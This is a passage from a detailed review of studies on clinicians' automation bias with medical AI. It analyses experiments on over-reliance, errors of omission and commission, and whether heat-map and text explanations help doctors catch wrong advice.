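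A newer experiment, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), found the opposite effect, though it did not study clinicians. Compared with no explanation, counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance on the AI, while those that gave a single value had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants. Counterfactual explanations therefore don't reliably make people more critical, and their effect may depend on their form and on what else people can see.

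### GITO's clinician experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested GITO in 2026 by asking clinicians to predict which of 205 intensive care patients would need re-intubation (putting the breathing tube back in) within six hours of the tube's removal. The patients had heart failure or acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The clinicians assessed every patient twice, once seeing only basic information and 12 hours of vital signs, and once also seeing GITO's predicted risk and an explanation of which measurements influenced it.

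Participants could not ask what would happen under another treatment, and they predicted an outcome rather than choosing a treatment. A doctor who knows that a patient has a 30% risk of re-intubation must still decide whether to remove the tube, because leaving it in has risks too. The experiment is therefore evidence about a risk prediction with an explanation, and only indirect evidence about GITO's what-if curves.

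| | Participants alone | Participants with GITO | GITO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all patients | 59.5% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| Share of re-intubations correctly predicted | 82.4% | 89.8% | 71.9% |
| Share of other patients correctly predicted | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| Time for all 205 patients | 205.6 minutes | 52.6 minutes | |

The third row follows from the first two if 89 patients (43%) needed re-intubation, the count that fits GITO's scores. Zhang and colleagues also give a count of 67 (33%), which produces a similar pattern. Predicting that nobody would need re-intubation would be right for about 57% of patients with the first count and 67% with the second. Participants working alone did little better than this baseline, or clearly worse.

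Participants with GITO were slightly less accurate than GITO alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute a similar gap among the medical students to students overriding correct predictions. But participants with GITO predicted many more of the re-intubations than GITO did alone. Missing a patient who needs re-intubation is more dangerous than a false alarm, so their caution may have been sensible even though it lowered their accuracy. Most of the participants' improvement over working without GITO came from fewer false alarms.

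The time participants spent on each patient fell from about a minute to 15 seconds, which is very little for reading 12 hours of vital signs, a predicted risk and an explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the explanations directed attention to the most important measurements. Participants may also have largely copied the prediction. The researchers argue against this because participants corrected many of their initial mistakes, but someone who always copied GITO would also have corrected about three-quarters of them if GITO's mistakes were unrelated to the participants'. Knowing how often participants followed GITO when it was wrong would be more informative.

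The order of the two rounds probably favoured GITO a little. Six participants worked alone first and three used GITO first, so most had already seen the patients when they got its help. If familiarity alone made the second round an hour faster, this imbalance would account for about 20 of the 153 minutes saved. But the three who started with GITO may have remembered its predictions when they worked alone, which would make its benefit look smaller.

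The paper is also unclear about how many people took part. The detailed description lists nine: three senior physicians, three residents and three medical students. Elsewhere the paper describes a study of three practising clinicians. The abstract says that clinicians' accuracy improved by 14.7%, but in the results the medical students improved by 14.7 percentage points and the group of nine by 13.7.

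GITO's own score of 75.6% may be too high. The researchers trained the risk model with outcome weights that correspond exactly to 67 re-intubations among 205 patients, which suggests that its training data included at least some of the patients in the experiment. If so, the score overstates how well the model would do with new patients, unless each prediction came from a version trained without that patient's data.

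### Treatment choices and patient outcomes

*Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) used what-if trajectories to write health plans. In 245 comparisons, clinicians gave 92.2% of these plans the top rating for contrasting the plan's benefits with carrying on as before, compared with 7.8% of ordinary plans. This gap is to be expected, because a what-if trajectory consists of such a contrast. The difference in biological plausibility was much smaller, 86.1% against 81.6%. Neither rating shows whether clinicians would have recommended something different, or whether anyone's health improved.

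The 2024 randomised trial *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making in fictional patients* examined treatment choice, though without what-if trajectories. Clinicians decided how long to treat fictional patients who had had blood clots in their veins, and some used a calculator that predicted each patient's risks. The calculator had little or no effect on these decisions, and the researchers suggest this was because clinicians were used to relying on general risks of another clot. A vast majority nevertheless said that the calculator contributed to their decisions, so a study that only asked for opinions would have overstated its effect.

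In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, a 2026 pilot study with 22 participants, physicians chose an antidepressant, saw an AI system's predictions and could then change their choice. They changed 33.3% of their choices (about six of 18) when they decided how much weight the system should give to each outcome, 15.8% (three of 19) when the weights were preset, and 26.3% (five of 19) in a baseline condition. If physicians had mainly adjusted the weights until the system agreed with them, they would probably have changed their choices less often when they set the weights themselves. But with so few choices, this is very weak evidence. Changing a choice also doesn't necessarily improve it.

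The closest evidence on patient outcomes comes from diabetes. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* describes a randomised trial among people who use automated insulin delivery, in which a device adjusts their insulin. The researchers built each person a digital twin, a model that simulates how their blood sugar responds to insulin. Every two weeks the system used the twin to optimise the device's settings, and it could replay past data to show what would have happened with other settings. Over six months, participants spent more time in the target blood sugar range, and their average blood sugar improved.

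This is encouraging, but the people asking the questions were patients, as *From narratives to numbers and back* explains. The trial also combined the what-if replays with automatic optimisation, so the replays may have contributed little. And someone with diabetes can try a new setting, see the result within days and change it back, whereas a doctor who chooses a vasopressor for a patient in septic shock can't go back and see what a different choice would have done.

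None of these studies randomised clinicians' access to what-if queries about treatment and then measured which treatments they chose or how their patients fared, so it is still unknown whether such queries improve treatment.

A first trial could use simulated patients, for whom researchers can work out the best choice. It could randomise clinicians to see only the patient's record, to see the record and a fixed pair of curves (one with the drug and one without), or to query the model freely. Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of querying. If about 60% of the choices in one group were right, the trial would need roughly 360 decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% in another, and more if each clinician made several decisions.

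Clinicians should write down a plan before their first query, and the software should log every curve they request. If they usually stop after a curve that supports the plan and continue after one that doesn't, they are searching for agreement. Researchers should also make some of the curves wrong, for example by hiding illness severity from the model so that a helpful drug appears to raise the risk of death. They could then see whether clinicians who can query freely discover the error or withhold the drug.

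## Measuring how often clinicians follow wrong advice

Every model produces some wrong curves, and how much harm they do depends on how clinicians respond. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an *error of commission*, a clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by raising the vasopressor dose because a forecast wrongly shows the pressure falling. In an *error of omission*, a clinician misses a problem that the system didn't flag, such as internal bleeding in a patient whose risk curve stays flat. The main experiments on these errors used images and written or simulated cases, not patient trajectories.

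### Separating automation bias from ordinary error

A case that misleads a model can also mislead a clinician, so researchers need to know how often clinicians make the same mistake without seeing the model's advice.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often doctors follow wrong advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the researchers showed them to the doctors in only 140, chosen at random.

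| How often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| When the AI was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |

Doctors made the same mistake as the wrong advice 57% of the time when they saw it and 40% of the time when it was hidden. Seeing the advice therefore accounts for only about 17 percentage points, and even this difference could be due to chance (p = .09). Without the hidden suggestions, doctors would have seemed to follow wrong advice 57% of the time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast imaging simulation, counts every match with a wrong suggestion as automation bias, so its rate includes mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

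In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect among 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions for written cases of acute respiratory failure. For conditions that the AI had nearly always misjudged, their treatment decisions were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions (p < .001). Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue may explain a little of the drop.

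Researchers can also record each clinician's judgement before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the outcomes that matter:

| First judgement | Advice | Clinician keeps the judgement | Clinician changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Appropriate self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance on AI |

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this approach with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI two weeks later. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test. In about 7% of the estimates made with AI, an expert who had been right switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction.

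That rate sounds low partly because it includes all the images the AI got right. If the AI was wrong about a quarter of the images, and experts working alone were right about 70% of those, the 7% would mean that experts gave up a right answer in 40% of the cases where they had one and the AI was wrong (0.07 / (0.25 × 0.7)). But an expert whose first estimate was close to 25% might have landed on the other side of 25% the second time even without AI. A second round without AI would have shown how often this happens.

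Some of this deference is not specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether or not it was labelled that way.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced but the researchers had actually chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

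| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Simulating the AI let the researchers decide when it would be wrong. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 (30%) is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. At that rate, the inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, the figure would be 77%, assuming they followed each wrong suggestion as often as before. They might well follow wrong suggestions more often, since people have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right.

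Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study can't show how the radiologists would have done without one. The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem because its nine readers saw the same 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the marks. Very experienced readers rated it as normal in 19 of 30 readings either way. Each group probably had only three people, so this only weakly suggests that enough experience can protect readers completely, and the mammography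 study contradicts that conclusion.

### Missing what the system didn't mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured errors of omission. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. The system had missed 14 of the cancers. For these 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without AI to 39% (between five and six) with it.

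The natural explanation is that readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance, but they may simply have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. That would also explain why their specificity for healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. Having half the readers start with AI would have helped to rule out this second explanation. Eye tracking gives some support to the first, since readers fixated slightly less often on the mammograms with missed cancers when they had AI (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47).

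A system can lead clinicians to leave conditions untreated even when it openly withholds advice. For one group, Jabbour and colleagues replaced predictions likely to be wrong with a message that the model "defers to you". Every clinician in this group had confirmed beforehand that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. They still left significantly more conditions untreated than clinicians did without AI. A trajectory display that shows nothing when there is little evidence could have a similar effect.

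### Physicians with training in AI

Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI would still follow its wrong advice. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

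| | Recommendations without inserted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These scores appear to average all six cases, so the harm in the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large. If both groups did equally well on the other three, physicians who received errors ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the affected cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

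The trial is good evidence that physicians can still follow wrong advice after training. It can't show whether training helps because, as Sánchez notes, it had no untrained group. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference between the two groups may be due to correct advice helping one of them.

### Autism diagnosis and confidence

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, 2026) studied ADIS, a system that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests whether the child has it. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each assessed four real cases, two with ADIS and two without. Their decisions were right 62.5% of the time when ADIS was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong.

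Participants were right in 20 of 32 decisions when ADIS was right and in 4 of 10 when it was wrong. Leroy and colleagues regard this gap as characteristic of automation bias, but it was not statistically significant. Participants were also right in 66.7% of decisions without ADIS, so even its right suggestions didn't appear to help. The fairest comparison uses one case, a child the researchers called River, whom ADIS wrongly judged not to have autism. Two of six participants were right about River with ADIS, and three of six were right without it. The researchers had also accidentally left in a sentence stating that River had autism, which at least half of each group apparently overlooked or disregarded.

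More worryingly, participants were no less confident when ADIS was wrong. On a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident), they averaged 1.40 when it was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. The difference was not significant, but their confidence should have fallen if they had noticed that something was wrong with the advice. Asking them how sure they were would therefore have revealed little about whether ADIS had misled them. Confidence was also higher with ADIS than without it (1.33 against 1.09, p = .058), although accuracy was no better.

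### Rejecting right advice

A clinician who ignored every suggestion would get a perfect score in a study that measured only over-reliance, but would get no benefit from the system. Researchers sometimes call this reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice *algorithm aversion*.

In the Spanish consultations where the AI was right, 36% of the doctors' first diagnoses didn't match its suggestion when it was hidden, and 18% didn't match when the doctors could see it. Showing the right suggestion therefore seems to have prevented about half of these mistakes.

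In a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, and a score of 92% for GPT-4 alone. Physicians who had copied GPT-4's answers would probably have done much better, but the trial didn't measure why access helped so little. Physicians may have dismissed good suggestions, or they may have asked poor questions and never received good suggestions, which would not be under-reliance.

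Reliance also varies between groups of clinicians. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, though they trusted these less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall. The dermatologists were assessing images in their specialty, so they may have had better reason to trust their own judgment.

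### Experience, training and time pressure

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found evidence that experts and people more confident in their own ability follow wrong advice less often. Rosbach and colleagues similarly found that experienced pathologists relied less on AI. But clinicians who rely less on AI may also reject more correct advice. In the autism study, participants who had completed their medical training were right in four of six decisions when ADIS was wrong, while trainees were right in none of four. When ADIS was right, the trained participants rejected its suggestion in 7 of 16 decisions, and trainees did so in 5 of 16.

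*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites studies suggesting that junior doctors gain the most from correct advice and lose the most from wrong advice. Whether they should use a system therefore depends on how often it is right. For example, if correct advice raised a junior doctor's accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 45, the system would help only if it were right more than three-quarters of the time.

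Besides training physicians, researchers have tried prompting them to scrutinise the advice, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Designers often hope that explanations will have the same effect.

Time pressure did not make Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists switch from right to wrong answers more often, but it made the wrong answers worse, because the experts moved further towards the AI's prediction. A common measure of this movement is the *weight of advice*:

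weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor expects the septic patient's pressure to be 60 mmHg at hour 12, sees a forecast of 76 and settles on 68. The doctor has moved 8 of the 16 mmHg toward the forecast, so the weight is 0.5. The new estimate is inside the target range rather than below it, which could be enough for the doctor to withhold a drug. Moving halfway can be reasonable because averaging two independent estimates often cancels some of their errors. It becomes a problem if the doctor moves just as far when there are good reasons to doubt the forecast.

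### From written cases to the bedside

Studies that use written cases could exaggerate automation bias. A doctor at the bedside can examine the patient, ask a colleague or order another test, and has more reason to be careful because a mistake could hurt someone. Researchers also include far more AI errors than most clinicians would see in practice.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. Two-thirds of the mammograms in Taib and colleagues' test showed cancer, but only a few in every thousand do in ordinary screening. The Harvard researcher Wolfe notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people are more likely to miss a disease when it is rarer. So readers who expect to find nothing might rely even more on the absence of a mark.

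Sánchez describes MASAI, a trial of real screening in Sweden that randomised almost 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced before the next screening were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000) than without it (1.76), which suggests that readers were not missing many cancers that the AI failed to mark. Readers with AI probably still made some errors of omission, but the system's benefits appear to have outweighed them.

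There is much less evidence of this kind for treatment decisions. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Only 26 concerned treatment, and four of those measured patients' outcomes.

Doctors may find a wrong trajectory harder to reject than a wrong mark on an image, because they can't look at the patient's blood pressure twelve hours from now the way a radiologist can look again at a marked spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Checking a forecast properly would take considerable effort, since the doctor would have to work out independently how the patient is likely to progress.

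Clinicians can soon find out from new readings that a forecast was wrong. They have no readings to check a what-if curve for a treatment the patient didn't receive, so a mistaken belief based on one could last much longer.

Researchers could measure these effects by showing clinicians the same patients with a correct forecast, a wrong forecast or none. Some wrong forecasts should predict a deterioration that never happens, to test for errors of commission, and others should look reassuring before a collapse, to test for errors of omission. They could then reveal the actual readings hour by hour and record how long clinicians take to stop relying on a wrong forecast.

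## Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Even physicians trained to question AI advice follow it when it is wrong, so many designers hope explanations will help them catch errors. If a display shows how a model reached its advice, a clinician should be able to see when the reasoning is bad and ignore the advice.

There is some reason to hope that explanations can help clinicians catch errors. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Researchers who examined its workings found that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors. The pattern was probably real, but the model could mislead staff in a hospital where priests visited for other reasons. However, those researchers were studying the model itself, while a clinician would have to notice the problem while deciding how to treat one patient.

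Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, set out the steps by which an explanation could help a clinician catch an error. The clinician sees unsafe advice and its explanation, notices that the explanation is deficient or doesn't justify the advice for this patient, and therefore rejects the advice. Any of these steps can fail. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference.

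If explanations expose errors, wrong advice should lower accuracy less when it comes with an explanation. If they only make people more willing to follow the AI, explanations will increase both the gain in accuracy from right advice and the loss from wrong advice.

### Heat maps over the wrong part of the X-ray

Sarah Jabbour, who later led the study of withheld predictions, and her colleagues published a large early test in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

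The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, and their accuracy was 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from standard models and three from deliberately biased models. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

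| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heat maps (95% CI) | Change in accuracy with heat maps (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased models | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians' accuracy with the biased models was 61.7% without heat maps and 63.9% with them. The confidence interval for the difference ranges from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have made no difference. Even a gain of 7.2 points would recover less than two-thirds of the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models.

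The researchers had tried to make the flaws obvious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the age-based model highlighted signs of age such as bone density, which are irrelevant to a lung infection. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. Without heat maps, clinicians lost accuracy mostly by diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have, and adding heat maps did little to prevent this.

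The trial doesn't show which step failed. Clinicians may have ignored the heat maps, or seen colour over the spine and assumed that the map was imprecise. The second reaction would be understandable, since *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, notes that Grad-CAM, a common method for drawing heat maps, may highlight broad regions instead of precise structures. A misplaced patch of colour can therefore come from an error in the model or only from an error in the map.

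With heat maps, the gain from the standard models was slightly larger and the loss from the biased ones slightly smaller, as expected if explanations help clinicians catch errors. But both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The trial also ran from April 2022 to January 2023, mostly before the release of ChatGPT, and clinicians today may be more alert to AI errors.

### Good explanations for wrong advice

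In the JAMA trial, the biased models' explanations were meant to look wrong. In practice, wrong advice can come with a sensible explanation and right advice with a poor one. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested all four combinations with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

Each participant assessed 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was present. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. The suggestions came without an explanation for 20 X-rays, with a heat map for 20, with a sentence or two of text for 20, and with both for the other 20. The researchers varied the order and told participants that each set came from a different AI, although the same model made all the suggestions.

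Three radiologists scored how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can score well even if the advice is wrong. For example, it might correctly describe a cloudy patch in the right lung but attribute it to bleeding when the cause is an infection. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median score and named the four combinations of high or low score with right or wrong advice.

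| | Less accurate explanation | More accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing: the reader has a reason to doubt the advice | Misleading: the wrong advice looks credible |
| **Right advice** | Confusing: the right advice looks doubtful | Convincing: the reader has a reason to accept the advice |

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of display. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text with a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. In the misleading cases, participants who saw only text were also 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation.

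When the AI's advice was right but its explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 percentage points more accurate with text than with heat maps. This gain has the same cause as the errors, because text made participants more willing to agree with the AI whatever the text contained. Overall, they agreed with 67.3% of suggestions that came with text alone and an average of 63.8% of the others.

Kayser and colleagues suggest that assertive or human-like language may make people trust the AI too much. Their text model learned from sentences in real radiology reports, so a wrong explanation would have sounded much like a colleague's report. Participants ranked the text version highest and the heat map lowest. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

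A heat map gives the reader a location to compare with the text. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the colour is over the right shoulder, the mismatch is a reason to check the X-ray again. This may be why adding heat maps to the text prevented the extra over-reliance. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice (the revealing and convincing cases), participants who saw both text and heat maps were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only text.

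Developers couldn't count on that gain, however. When the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the advice, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 with the combination, although the second result could be due to chance (p = .06). To show only explanations that match, a developer would have to know in advance which advice was wrong. Reading the explanations also increased the time participants spent on each X-ray, from 36 seconds with no explanation to 43 seconds with text and a heat map.

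### Text explanations and laypeople

Modern language models can write an explanation for almost any prediction. A study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 tested the effect of such explanations on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. Its title is *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. More detailed figures come from the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose main results for laypeople match those Columbia reports from the published version.

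The laypeople looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI system was right about ten and wrong about two. Each participant saw the system's predictions in one of four forms: with only a confidence score, with a heat map, with similar images from other patients, or with text.

| What came with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
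|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text gave the largest overall improvement, but this depends on how often the AI was right. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, the net effect of the display is:

net effect = p × gain when right − (1 − p) × loss when wrong

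In the experiment p was 10/12, or 83.3%:

- with text: 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1 = about +7.7 points
- with a confidence score only: 0.833 × 8.6 − 0.167 × 14.6 = about +4.7 points

If the AI were right only half the time and people reacted in the same way, both displays would do harm, and text would do more:

- with text: 0.5 × 13.4 − 0.5 × 21.1 = −3.9 points
- with a confidence score only: 0.5 × 8.6 − 0.5 × 14.6 = −3.0 points

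The two displays stop helping at almost the same level of AI accuracy, about 61% with text and 63% with only a confidence score. People might react differently to an AI that was wrong half the time, especially if they found out about its mistakes.

Text explanations made the gain about 1.6 times as large as with a confidence score alone, and the loss about 1.4 times as large. If they had helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, the loss should have shrunk. Heat maps and similar images also increased both the gain and the loss, but by less. So none of the explanations seems to have helped laypeople spot the AI's errors, and they mostly increased the influence of its predictions.

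The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, but missing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor. Across all four displays, AI raised accuracy by 6.1 points overall, mostly by reducing false alarms. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points for harmless moles. Since half the photographs showed melanomas, accuracy for those must have risen by only about one point.

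How Xu and colleagues produced the text helps explain why it didn't reveal mistakes. One system made the diagnoses. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, then had to justify every diagnosis, including the wrong ones, without access to the first system's reasoning.

In one case, an unusual-looking but harmless mole was diagnosed as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves, a recognised warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented signs. More often they cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present, which a layperson would find hard to dispute. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

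### Did the physicians catch the errors?

The primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of many different skin diseases. Their first diagnosis was right for 11.5% of the images without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. A prediction without an explanation helped the most (25.8 points) and one with a text explanation helped the least (17.7 points), but the difference was not significant.

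When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice because they check it against their own knowledge, whereas laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion. This theory is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence for it because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. If the images the AI got wrong were about as hard as the rest, physicians would have diagnosed only 11.5% of them correctly without AI, so following every wrong prediction would have lowered their accuracy by only 11.5 percentage points. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another at the AI's suggestion would not have changed their accuracy.

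The clinicians in the JAMA trial were right 73% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had much more room to fall, and it fell by 11 points. A fairer test of the physicians' resistance would use diseases they usually recognise.

Better evidence that expertise matters comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Text also appeared to make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without AI (p = .018). Among laypeople, text weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong.

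Xu and colleagues also tested whether it matters when people see the AI's prediction. Everyone assessed each image twice. Half the participants decided alone and then saw the prediction, while the others saw the prediction first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, for both laypeople (p = .65) and physicians (p = .57).

The order may still have affected how much people deferred to the AI. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only about images that the AI also got right. Among laypeople, seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group that saw text. Columbia DBMI describes this as particularly strong deference and a weak point in physicians' resistance.

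That is too confident. The experiment had eight combinations of order and explanation, so each probably included about 19 physicians, and an increase of 19 points would be about four people. The definition of deference also works poorly for such a hard task. A physician who ignored the AI and judged 11.5% of images correctly would still have had about a three in four chance of missing every image the AI got wrong. Asking clinicians to judge first is sensible because it records their opinion before they see the advice, but this experiment doesn't show that it makes their final decisions more accurate.

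### Where intensive care doctors looked

If explanations help clinicians reject bad advice, clinicians should at least look at them when the advice seems wrong. Nagendran and colleagues tested this with 19 intensive care doctors, who wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulation suite with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse.

Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis. After examining a patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the doctor could change the doses. The recommendations were invented. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

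Every recommendation came with four explanations at once:

- how much better the recommended doses were than the alternatives, according to the AI
- how the doses would change the predicted risk of death
- the five measurements that contributed most to the recommendation
- the three earlier patients who had most influenced the AI's training

The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. The researchers attribute nearly all of this difference to the recommendation itself. They found no clear increase in attention to the explanations, and conclude that explanations didn't appear to protect the doctors from bad advice.

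The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Average fixations on each explanation rose from 75 with safe advice to 94 with unsafe advice, but with 19 doctors the study was too small to tell whether the increase was real. A larger study might well find that doctors do look at explanations more when something seems wrong.

The study's design is also a problem, because the four explanations for each patient were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. Nothing in the list of five measurements, for example, distinguished a sensible dose from a dangerous one. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Although the study can show where doctors looked, it couldn't have shown that a good explanation helps them spot a bad recommendation.

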